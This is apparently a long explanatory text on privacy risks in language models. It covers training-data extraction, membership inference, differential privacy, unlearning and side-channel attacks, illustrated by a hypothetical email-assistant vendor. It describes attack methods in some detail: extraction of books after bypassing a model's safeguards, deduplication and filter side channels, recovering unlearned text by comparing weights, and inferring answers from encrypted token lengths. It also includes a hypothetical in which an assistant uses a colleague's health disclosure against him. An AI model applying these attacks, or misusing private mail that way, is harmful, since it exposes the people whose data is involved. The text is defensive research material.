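One proposed test for memorisation compares each passage with similar ones that the model certainly didn't see. A passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher than nearly all of them. With 999 comparison passages and a tolerated error rate of 1%, for example, at most nine may score as high as the passage being tested.

Researchers gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion weights and public training data, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from that data. They checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next ten tokens exactly. It did for 7.54% of these passages, but also for 1.84% of comparable passages from outside the training data. About a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length were therefore predictable text.

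Extraction can also understate memorisation. For 50-token passages from books, Llama 3.1 70B counted as having memorised a passage if its probability of generating it was above a threshold, which was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Nobody could run the model often enough to see a passage just above that threshold appear, but an attacker who holds the weights can compute its probability directly.

Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against reciting training data, with mixed results. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 70.3% from Grok 3, without needing to get around any refusals (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Across the eleven copyrighted books they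 tried, most experiments yielded 10% or less.

A bestseller probably appears in the training data many times, in full or in quotations, while most private emails appear once. Memorisation is very uneven. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

Some text in emails does recur, however. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tried to extract email addresses and phone numbers from models whose training data included the published mail of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. They extracted more from larger models, and values that the data repeated more often were easier to extract. In the assistant's training mail, the phone number in an employee's signature may therefore be at greater risk than a confidential letter she sent once.

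### Working out who was in the data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether the developer trained the model on it. The answer can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro give the example of a model trained on the records of people with a health condition, where knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

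Membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data, work because models tend to predict their training data better than other data. But some records are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them, so the strongest attacks compare the target model with reference models. The attacker trains many of these, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model's behavior on that record resembles more closely.

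Strong membership inference attacks on language models take a great deal of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They reported the attack's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record the model wasn't trained on. Guessing gives 0.5. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC never reached 0.7.

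More training passes over the data made the attack stronger. For a model with 44 million weights, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. This is a concern for the email vendor because developers often make several passes when they fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a small dataset.

Even a fairly accurate attack can be wrong about most of the records it flags. Suppose it catches 20% of the records that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one candidate in a thousand was in the data, then out of 100,000 candidates it correctly flags 20 and wrongly flags 999. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that precision falls substantially for this reason when developers use standard methods to stop a model from fitting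 its training data too closely. It concludes that those methods can give strong practical protection without reducing the model's accuracy.

That is encouraging for the average record, but attacks are likely to affect some people more than others. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the records most open to membership inference and those most open to extraction, so a model that does well on one test may do badly on the other. A better attack may also appear after the vendor releases the model. Differential privacy instead gives a limit that applies to every record and every attack.

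### Differential privacy as a formula

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. Let M be a computation that involves randomness, such as training a model, and let S be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

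P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same is true with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ.

Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that Anna's message was or wasn't in the training data. If δ is ignored, then however closely he studies the model, whatever he finds is at most e^ε times as likely with her message as without it. By Bayes' rule, his odds of 1 to 1 become at most e^ε to 1, so the probability he assigns to her message being there is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The table also shows an attacker who starts with a probability of one in a thousand.

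| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty, starting at 50% | Highest certainty, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, an attacker learns almost nothing. At ε = 2, the attacker may learn a good deal about one message. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows near-certainty, although real attacks may be much less successful.

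The allowance δ covers rare cases in which the limit fails. A program that only published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and δ at one in a million, it would publish one record on average. Engineers therefore usually want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows and weakens gradually with each further computation on the same data. In the simplest calculation, the values of ε add, so two computations at ε = 1 give ε = 2. Using the finished model doesn't weaken the guarantee, since its answers depend on the training data only through the weights.

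The guarantee covers only what the attacker learns because Anna's record was in the data. It doesn't stop the model from guessing an illness from her phrasing, and Cavallaro and De Cristofaro note that any useful model must reveal something about the people it is applied to.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

The usual way to train a model is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The developer takes a batch of records, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes this in a few places:

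1. **Sample.** The software picks each batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. **Clip.** It computes a separate gradient for each record. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the software shrinks it to length C without changing its direction. An odd message with a rare name may produce a very large gradient, but after clipping it can't influence the weights more than any other message can.
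3. **Add noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to each number in the total. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
4. **Update.** It divides the noisy total by the expected batch size and uses the result to adjust the weights.
5. **Account.** Each step may reveal a little about the records in its batch. A program called a privacy accountant combines all the steps into a total ε for a chosen δ.

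If gᵢ is the gradient for record i and B is the expected batch size, the noisy average in step 4 is

(1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient.

Clipping makes the calculation possible by setting a fixed limit on how much one record can change the total. Without that limit, no fixed amount of noise would be enough to hide every record.

*VaultGemma* (2025), a report by Google researchers, describes a model with about a billion weights, trained with an average batch of 517,989 text sequences and a σ of about 0.614. Noise of 0.614C in each of a billion numbers has a total length of about 19,000C, while one sequence contributes at most C. An average batch could contribute up to 518,000C if all its sequences' contributions pointed the same way. Patterns that many sequences share therefore survive the noise, which is why private training needs such large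 batches.

An attacker who knew a sequence's exact gradient could ignore most of the noise by looking only in that gradient's direction. The noise there is 0.614C and the signal is up to C, so the noise alone gives little protection. But by a rough calculation from the size of the dataset, each sequence is in only about four of the 100,000 batches, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. The random sampling in the first step therefore provides much of the protection.

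### What privacy cost VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD on the 13 trillion tokens it had used for its Gemma 2 models. This training guarantees differential privacy with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start.

The value of δ is less strict than it looks. Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 13 billion sequences, so δ is roughly one divided by the number of sequences rather than much smaller. This is only a mild concern with the kind of noise DP-SGD uses, because the same training run also satisfies the definition of differential privacy at smaller values of δ with a somewhat larger ε.

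The researchers tested VaultGemma for memorisation in the same way as earlier Gemma models. They took about a million samples from the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some of the text, but the researchers detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, even when they counted continuations that differed slightly from the original.

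The loss in quality was large. This table shows the percentage of correct answers in three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, no privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

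GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Google's researchers describe the overall result as similar to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the performance lost to privacy, because Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training method.

An independent evaluation reached a similar conclusion. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and asked them to write the text. Another model split that text into individual claims and checked them against the real articles. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data as VaultGemma but twice its size. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although those articles were written after its release.

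The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about whether the source supported a claim, so small differences in these scores mean little. But VaultGemma scored lower than all three ordinary Gemma models on all three sets of topics. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, so a model that fails to learn a fact tends to write something false instead of leaving the fact out.

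### Private fine-tuning for the email vendor

The vendor could take a model someone else trained on public text and use DP-SGD only when fine-tuning it on customers' mail. *VaultGemma* warns that this leaves the original training data unprotected, and that calling such a model private can mislead people. This approach would still be enough to keep the vendor's promise to its own customers.

It is less certain whether the model would learn anything useful from the mail. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning without differential privacy raised the share of correct claims on recent AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the share was only 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly below the starting point. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model already knew.

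In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 was trained for fifteen passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, with some facts appearing more often than others. At ε = 30, the model learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times in each pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even at that frequency. By the formula, ε = 13 would still allow an attacker to go from even odds to 99.9998% certainty. The vendor could therefore lose most of the benefit of fine-tuning while the formal guarantee was still very weak.

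That result comes from a tiny dataset, and a larger one helps a lot. VaultGemma used less noise at ε = 2 than the GPT-2 experiment did at ε = 13, and it learned far more, largely because each sequence was such a small part of its training data. A company with a few million emails falls somewhere between the two.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that DP-SGD is often the wrong choice because it protects against an attacker who holds the weights, while most companies let customers see only a model's answers. On this view, these companies would accept DP-SGD's drawbacks to defend against an attacker they don't face. The objection is reasonable for the email assistant, which runs on the vendor's servers, though the vendor then depends on nobody stealing the weights. It doesn't apply to VaultGemma, whose weights anyone can download.

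### A sequence is not a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's software packed documents into sequences of that length, so one sequence may contain several short documents, and a long document may fill several sequences. The sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

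If someone's information appears in k sequences, the general rule for groups of records raises the limit from ε to kε. At ε = 2, an attacker who starts at even odds can reach at most 88% certainty about one sequence, 98% about two that he knows were included or left out together, and 99.75% about three. With seven sequences, the limit is so close to 100% that it is meaningless. The allowance δ grows as well. An actual attack might achieve much less, but the guarantee no longer rules out near-certainty.

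A person's mailbox could repeat the same private detail far more than seven times. Anna's phone number, for example, might be in the signature of 2,000 messages, each in a different training sequence. A model could satisfy the differential privacy guarantee for every sequence and still learn the number, because DP-SGD allows it to learn what many sequences have in common.

The vendor can offer stronger protection by treating all of a customer's mail as a single record. It would then clip the mailbox's combined gradient, so that a person with 2,000 messages has no more influence than a person with ten. The number of records would fall from millions of messages to perhaps thousands of customers, and the model would lose much more quality.

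Even this wouldn't protect everyone. The landlord writes to all his tenants, so his name and bank details are in dozens of mailboxes, and removing any one mailbox hardly changes what the model learns about him. To protect him, the vendor would have to identify every message that concerns him, including other people's messages that mention him.

### When the rest of the system leaks

Repetition weakens the guarantee, which is a reason to remove duplicates before training. Most developers of large models do this, and it greatly reduces memorisation. But *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that removing duplicates can reveal who was in the data.

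The paper uses "side channel" for leaks through the ordinary software around a model, such as filters. The privacy analysis of the model leaves this software out. An attacker can exploit these leaks without access to the weights or the machine.

Some software that removes duplicates from training data deletes every copy. An attacker who can add pictures to a training set can use this to find out whether a certain picture is already there. He adds a copy with a deliberately wrong label. If the original is in the set, the software deletes both. If it isn't, his copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. He can then query the trained model to check whether it learned that label.

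Debenedetti and colleagues tested their attack on a standard set of small photographs. With one added picture per target, it identified 98% of the pictures in the training set and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the others. An ordinary membership inference attack identified 2.7% at the same error rate. They also describe a version for text, in which an attacker who knows the wording of a medical form, except for the diagnosis, plants passages for each possible diagnosis and finds out which ones the software removed.

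DP-SGD does not prevent attacks that exploit the removal of near-duplicates before training. Its proof compares two datasets that differ in one record when training starts. In one experiment, the attacker added 256 pictures that were each similar to a target picture but not to one another. The software removed them only if the target was in the collected data, so the two datasets that reached DP-SGD differed in 256 records instead of one.

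The researchers then used the success of their attack to estimate the smallest ε that could be true of the whole system.

| ε according to DP-SGD | Lowest ε consistent with the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

An attacker who starts at even odds should reach at most 73% certainty at ε = 1, but at ε = 7.5 the limit is 99.9%. The DP-SGD software had no bug, and its calculation was correct for the data it received. The setup favours the attacker by assuming they know the target in advance and can get hundreds of files into the training data, but the differential privacy guarantee covers that case too.

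A filter meant to stop a model from repeating its training data can itself reveal what is in that data. Some products check each answer against a list of passages from the training data. If a user can get the model to write a passage, the passage isn't on the list, but if the filter blocks a passage that the model would otherwise complete easily, it probably is. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to work out that the training data for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with such a filter, ended in October 2021.

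They also simulated a filter whose list included 1,000 secret keys of the kind programmers use to log in to other machines. By querying the system repeatedly, they recovered about 90% of the keys, at an average of around 340,000 queries. The keys were only in the filter's list and not in the model's training data, so training the model with DP-SGD would not have prevented the leak.

Defences against attackers can also reveal information about training data. In federated learning, many people's devices train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to its weights. A defence called FoolsGold gives less influence to participants whose changes look too similar, because they may be one attacker with several accounts. An attacker can therefore imitate a particular person's data and check whether his own changes affect the model. If they don't, that person is probably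 taking part. In a small simulation, this worked 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a well-informed attacker without this clue. Filters that compare different users' queries to a running system can leak those queries in a similar way.

A model's token list can also reveal training data, because developers build it from the most common pieces of text in a dataset. GPT-2's list contains the usernames of several people who posted often on Reddit. Google reused an existing token list for VaultGemma and describes that list as non-private. The model's privacy guarantee also starts after sampling and packing, so it doesn't cover Google's earlier decisions about the data. These gaps matter little for public web text, but a hospital that built a token list from its own patient records could expose rare names.

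Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates because leaving them in is much worse in ordinary use. A correct guarantee for the whole system would have to account for duplicate removal and every other step that depends on the data.

The email vendor could avoid much of this difficulty with simpler steps. If it treats each customer's mail as one record, it can remove duplicates only within each mailbox, so that one customer's data never affects how another's is processed. It can discard unsuitable messages using fixed rules applied to one message at a time. It can use a token list built from public text and leave customers' mail out of any list that filters the model's answers.

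## Purpose, deletion and other privacy duties that secrecy does not meet

Even if the vendor trained its model so that nobody could extract any messages from it, the assistant could still harm people with mail it is authorized to read.

Suppose Anna manages a small team. In March her colleague Ben wrote that he would be in hospital for two days and asked her to arrange cover. In June Anna asks her AI assistant to recommend someone to lead a new project and send the director her reasons. The assistant finds Ben's message in her mailbox and tells the director that Carla is the safer choice because Ben has had health problems. No attacker is involved. The information is correct, Anna is allowed to read it and to write to the director, and nobody else sees the email. But Ben mentioned the hospital so that Anna could arrange cover, and he lost the role because the assistant used that information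 in its recommendation.

Brooks and colleagues counted this kind of harm as a privacy risk, not a security risk, because the system was only doing what it was permitted to do.

### Contextual integrity, applied to Anna's request

In her theory of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of its context. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) sets out the five parameters that describe a flow. A flow violates contextual integrity if any one of these parameters breaks the norms.

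| Parameter | Ben's message in March | The assistant's email in June |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Ben | Ben |
| Sender | Ben | Anna, through the assistant |
| Recipient | Anna | The director |
| Information type | Dates of a hospital stay | Health problems |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes) | In confidence, to arrange cover | As a reason to choose someone else |

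CaMeL's labels could stop this email if they listed Anna as the only permitted reader of Ben's message.

But suppose Anna asks for a recommendation that only she will read. The recipient is Anna, as in March, and only the transmission principle has changed. A list of readers doesn't record that principle. If the assistant ranks Ben lower without saying why, the output doesn't mention his health, so a check on outgoing text would find nothing.

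The theory also doesn't supply the norms. According to *Privacy Conductor*, some researchers have translated legislation into formal logic, and others have surveyed people about invented cases. The assistant would learn little about Anna's office from either. If the director has to approve sick leave, for instance, Ben may expect Anna to pass the dates on.

Language models can recognize some of these norms but don't reliably follow them. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites earlier findings that models disclose sensitive information even when they show that they understand the boundary. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tests agents on tasks with real tool calls across several applications, because a model that can correctly judge a described information flow may still produce an inappropriate one while carrying out a task.

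*CI-Work* (2026) gave agents 125 invented workplace tasks, each with four pieces of information the task needed and four the agent should have withheld. Violation rates ranged from 15.80% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87% for Grok-3. Both models date from early 2025, and language models wrote most of the test material and judged the results, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

### Deleting a row and deleting an influence

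Ben later leaves the company and asks the vendor to delete his data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives him a right to erasure, with exceptions such as data that the vendor must keep by law. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond, or up to 90 with an extension.

Deleting Ben's mail from the database is easier than removing its influence from the model. An engineer selects every message in his account, deletes them and runs the same search again to confirm that nothing is left. But Ben had ticked the consent box, so his mail was also used to train the model.

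Suppose the software processed one of Ben's messages at step 3,000 of training. The vendor could have recorded how that step changed the weights, but subtracting the change would not remove the message's influence, because every later gradient was computed from weights that the message had altered. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, found no efficient way to measure what one record did to the final weights. Training is also partly random, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. Nobody can therefore check a deletion by comparing the weights with those of a model trained without Ben's mail.

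Researchers instead compare probabilities. Let D be the training data and F the part to delete, called the forget set. Exact unlearning produces every possible model with the same probability as training from scratch on D without F. Approximate unlearning only requires the two sets of probabilities to be close. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) includes a version that applies the limits ε and δ from differential privacy, but compares the model after unlearning with a model retrained without F.

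A model trained with differential privacy already satisfies this for any single record, without any unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that some experts therefore see no need to remove a person's data from such a model. Bourtoule and colleagues disagree, because differential privacy keeps a record's influence small but never reduces it to zero. The guarantee also weakens as the number of records to be removed grows, so the argument for leaving the model alone is less convincing for a whole mailbox than for one message.

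### Retraining on shards

The certain way to remove Ben's influence is to delete his mail and train again from the beginning. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the cost with a method they call SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training):

1. The engineer divides the training data into shards, for example 20, and puts each record in only one of them.
2. She trains a separate model on each shard.
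3. Within a shard, she adds the data in slices, for example 50, and saves the weights before adding each one.
4. To answer a question, the 20 models vote.
5. To delete a record, she finds its shard, loads the weights saved before its slice arrived, and retrains that one model from there.

With 20 shards and 50 slices, this method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

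For 39 requests on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast. This is largely because 39 requests spread at random over 20 shards will hit about 17 of them on average, so the engineer has to retrain nearly everything. Accuracy also fell by 19.45 points, because each model learned from a twentieth of the data. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures cut that loss to about two points.

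SISA also leaves the vendor with a thousand sets of saved weights. When the vendor deletes Ben's record, it has to discard every set it saved after the record arrived, or his data remain in the archive.

Bogen and colleagues point out that developers can't apply such methods to a model they have already trained in the ordinary way, and that the methods are very expensive at the scale of generative AI. The email vendor has an easier problem, because it only fine-tunes. It could train a small add-on to the model for each client company, using only that company's mail. If a client left, the vendor would delete its add-on. If Ben asked for deletion, the vendor could keep its promise to him by retraining one add-on on his former colleagues' mail, which would take an afternoon. However, the add-ons would learn less than a model trained on every client's mail.

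### Pushing the text out, or filtering it

Most unlearning methods for large language models make small changes to the existing weights. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the text to be forgotten. If it goes on too long, it damages the model's other knowledge, so a variant called gradient difference also lowers the loss on text that the model should keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to prefer other answers, using a copy of the original model to keep the process stable.

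These methods take far less computation than retraining, but none of them guarantees that the result resembles a retrained model. Researchers also disagree on how to classify them. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression rather than unlearning. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks, classifies the same two methods as approximate unlearning and treats suppression as a separate subject.

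The vendor can also leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's answers. But as Bogen and colleagues observe, a filter may need to keep the information it suppresses. To block Ben's phone number, it has to hold the number after he asked the vendor to delete it. Storing a scrambled version would help little, because anyone who has the filter can scramble every possible phone number and look for a match. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without the filter.

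### Recovering "unlearned" text

Developers often test unlearning by asking about the deleted material and taking the model's single most likely answer. Real products usually pick each token with some randomness, so Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked each question many times and scored the most revealing answer. If S₁ to S_k measure how closely k answers match the deleted fact, then

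leak@k = the expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

Even a small chance of a leak in each answer adds up over many answers, as it does with repeated phishing attempts. Across almost all the methods and settings that Reisizadeh and colleagues tried, leakage rose sharply with k, the number of answers sampled.

One test of unlearning asks for the number of a new bus route in a news article that the model was supposed to forget. After unlearning by three different methods, the model's most likely answer was irrelevant, but the worst of 64 answers gave the correct number, 669. The worst of 64 answers from a model retrained without the article was also correct. The retrained model probably guessed, since the question mentions that the new route replaces the 666. A test that counts every correct answer as a leak would therefore fail a model that had never seen the article, so the scores are much more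 informative when compared with those of a retrained model.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a fix: question the model repeatedly during unlearning and add its most revealing answers to the text it must forget. On one benchmark, this reduced leakage to almost nothing over 128 answers. As with the defences against adversarial examples, the next step would be to test the fix against an attack designed with knowledge of it.

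Other tests look inside the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that simple tools could still read information about the deleted data from the model's internal calculations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports the same pattern and proposes training the model until such a tool fails. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data tends to bring the forgotten content back. Ideally, this wouldn't happen with a retrained model. The email vendor fine-tunes regularly, so a routine update could undo Ben's deletion without anyone there noticing.

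*TRACE* needs no clue about the deleted text, only the weights from before and after unlearning. Companies often keep both sets so that they can audit a change or reverse it. A model stores an embedding for each token, and unlearning changes the embeddings of tokens in the deleted text. Comparing the two sets of weights gives the attacker a short list of tokens. He then builds sentences one token at a time, keeping those with the highest score:

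score = (PPL_new − PPL_old) / (PPL_old)^A

Perplexity (PPL) is low for text to which a model assigns a high probability. A high score therefore marks text that is likely under the old model but not under the new one. The exponent A grows with sentence length, so the search allows odd beginnings and becomes stricter as the sentence gets longer.

Across six unlearning methods on Llama 2 7B, the attack recovered between 90% and 96% of the deleted samples word for word from a benchmark about the lives of fictional authors. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, it recovered between 65% and 71%. The researchers had fine-tuned each model on the text, so the models had probably memorised it far better than most of their training data. That is close to the email vendor's situation, though, and a thief who copied its archive of model versions would have everything the attack requires.

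Even exact unlearning doesn't fully protect against someone who has the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on a benchmark, then repeated the fine-tuning from the start without a tenth of the data. An attacker who knew the first half of each deleted passage tried to reproduce the rest exactly by pushing the new model's probabilities further in the direction of the old model's.

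| Model | Success with the new model only | With the old model only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that unlearning can increase leakage. The table supports this for someone who kept the old model, especially with Phi-1.5. Against everyone else, retraining worked very well, and on Llama 2 most of the danger came from the old model by itself. The vendor's best response is probably to destroy the old version as soon as the new one passes its tests, though a developer who has published the weights can't do that.

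### What unlearning can promise

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance. They distinguish removal, which takes data out before training, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely, and argue that neither can replace the other. Suppressing Ben's phone number leaves it in the weights, and even after removal, a model that has learned the format of phone numbers can still generate it. As with differential privacy, the model can also still guess at Ben's health from what it learned about other people.

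The user can also bring deleted information back. This objection matters a great deal for the email assistant, because Ben's old messages are still in Anna's mailbox. If she asks about him, the assistant fetches them and answers as if the vendor had never unlearned anything. The vendor would have to decide whether Ben's request covers Anna's copies. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with family photographs that also show other people.

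Still, these arguments are stronger against unlearning as a general way to control what models say than against a narrow promise to retrain without Ben's mail. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal alone may be enough if the problem is lack of consent to the training. They suggest that regulators ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing a specified set of data, judged against a model retrained without it. In their example, a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions that it had no right to use. The model later refuses to answer the questions in that dataset, but it still uses the skill it gained to solve other hard problems. It would pass an unlearning test based on the original questions. The stricter definition would at least help Ben know what he is getting, because a vendor that has only installed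 a filter shouldn't tell him that its model has unlearned his data.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

Whether the right to erasure applies to a model's weights is still disputed. If a model contains no personal data, Ben has nothing in it to erase. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's national privacy regulators agree on common positions, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous.

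The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, answers that it doesn't, and that regulators have to judge each case. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if no record is visible there. Some models are clearly not anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate his voice. To count as anonymous, a model has to pass two tests:

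- The likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model is insignificant.
- So is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

Both tests take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and any extra information the person might have. The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average rate of memorisation isn't enough. An old version of the model seems to be the sort of extra information the EDPB has in mind, so archiving old versions carelessly could weaken a claim of anonymity.

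If the email vendor's model isn't anonymous, running it involves processing personal data. A client that uses someone else's model should check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully, in more detail where the risks are higher. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the original training was unlawful. A developer that may have trained its model unlawfully therefore has a strong reason to argue that the model is anonymous, which is why regulators have good reason to test that claim with real attacks.

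### How much to log

Security engineers want full records of what an agent reads, writes and does. After an attack like EchoLeak, in which the assistant concealed the malicious email, such records could show where the instructions came from. But logs of prompts and outputs copy private mail into another database. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, companies may process only the personal data they need for their purpose.

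The EDPB's opinion applies a three-step test for "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds for using personal data without consent. First, the company must name an interest that is lawful, specific and real, and the opinion gives better threat detection as an example. Second, it must show that the processing serves that interest, that no less intrusive method would, and that the amount of data is proportionate. Third, the interests of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its own, which depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. The company can add safeguards to shift this balance in its favour, but measures that the law already requires don't count.

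The vendor would struggle to justify storing every prompt and answer in full, because a smaller log would serve most of the same purposes. For each tool call, it could record the time, the tool, the recipient, the policy's decision and the IDs of the messages the model had read. Investigators could then trace a leak to the email that caused it, if that email still exists. An attacker might have the assistant delete it, so for a few weeks the tool runner could keep a sealed copy of anything the assistant deletes.

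That copy would also preserve messages that an employee deleted for good reasons. The three steps don't determine how many days to keep it, so the company has to choose a period and defend it. Employees may well accept a sealed copy if the vendor tells them about it beforehand and only investigators can open it. They would have far more reason to object if the vendor trained its next model on the copies, or if their employer searched them to find out who was planning to leave.

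## Leaks from the machinery that runs a model

A vendor that logs very little can still leak what Anna asks her assistant. Outsiders can measure how long an answer takes and how many bytes it contains, and either side channel can reveal something about the text. To find such leaks, an engineer has to know how a language model produces text and how the computers running it store and send that text.

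### The length of each word

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, stops anyone on the network from reading the assistant's messages, but it doesn't hide their length. With the usual ciphers, an encrypted message is longer than the original by a constant amount. The length of a whole answer reveals little, but most assistants stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user can start reading. An eavesdropper can then learn the length of nearly every word, in order.

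Suppose Anna asks why a colleague is away, and the assistant answers "Ben is in hospital". If each word is one token and includes the space before it, the tokens have 3, 3, 3 and 9 characters. If the service sends each token in its own message, and formatting and encryption add 100 bytes to each, an eavesdropper on the office Wi-Fi sees messages of 103, 103, 103 and 109 bytes. She can work out the 100 by opening her own account with the service, then subtract it to get the token lengths. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token. With those, she would see 103, 106, 109 and 118 bytes, and the differences would give her the lengths of the later tokens.

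"Amy is in Budapest" has the same lengths, so the eavesdropper still has to guess. But if the previous sentence was about sick leave, "hospital" is much more likely. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make such guesses. One model reconstructed the first sentence of an answer from its token lengths. A second reconstructed the rest, using each guessed sentence as context for the next. The researchers also trained the models on sample answers from the assistant under attack, because assistants tend to repeat certain phrases.

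The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%. Eleven of the sixteen services tested were vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. The attack recovers only answers, so the eavesdropper has to infer the question, which is often easy. Cloudflare, an internet company that also runs AI models, responded by adding a random amount of extra text to each message.

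### Picking out one topic

A government doesn't need the exact words to find out who is asking about a forbidden subject. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested 28 models from many companies to see whether an internet provider could recognise a topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages.

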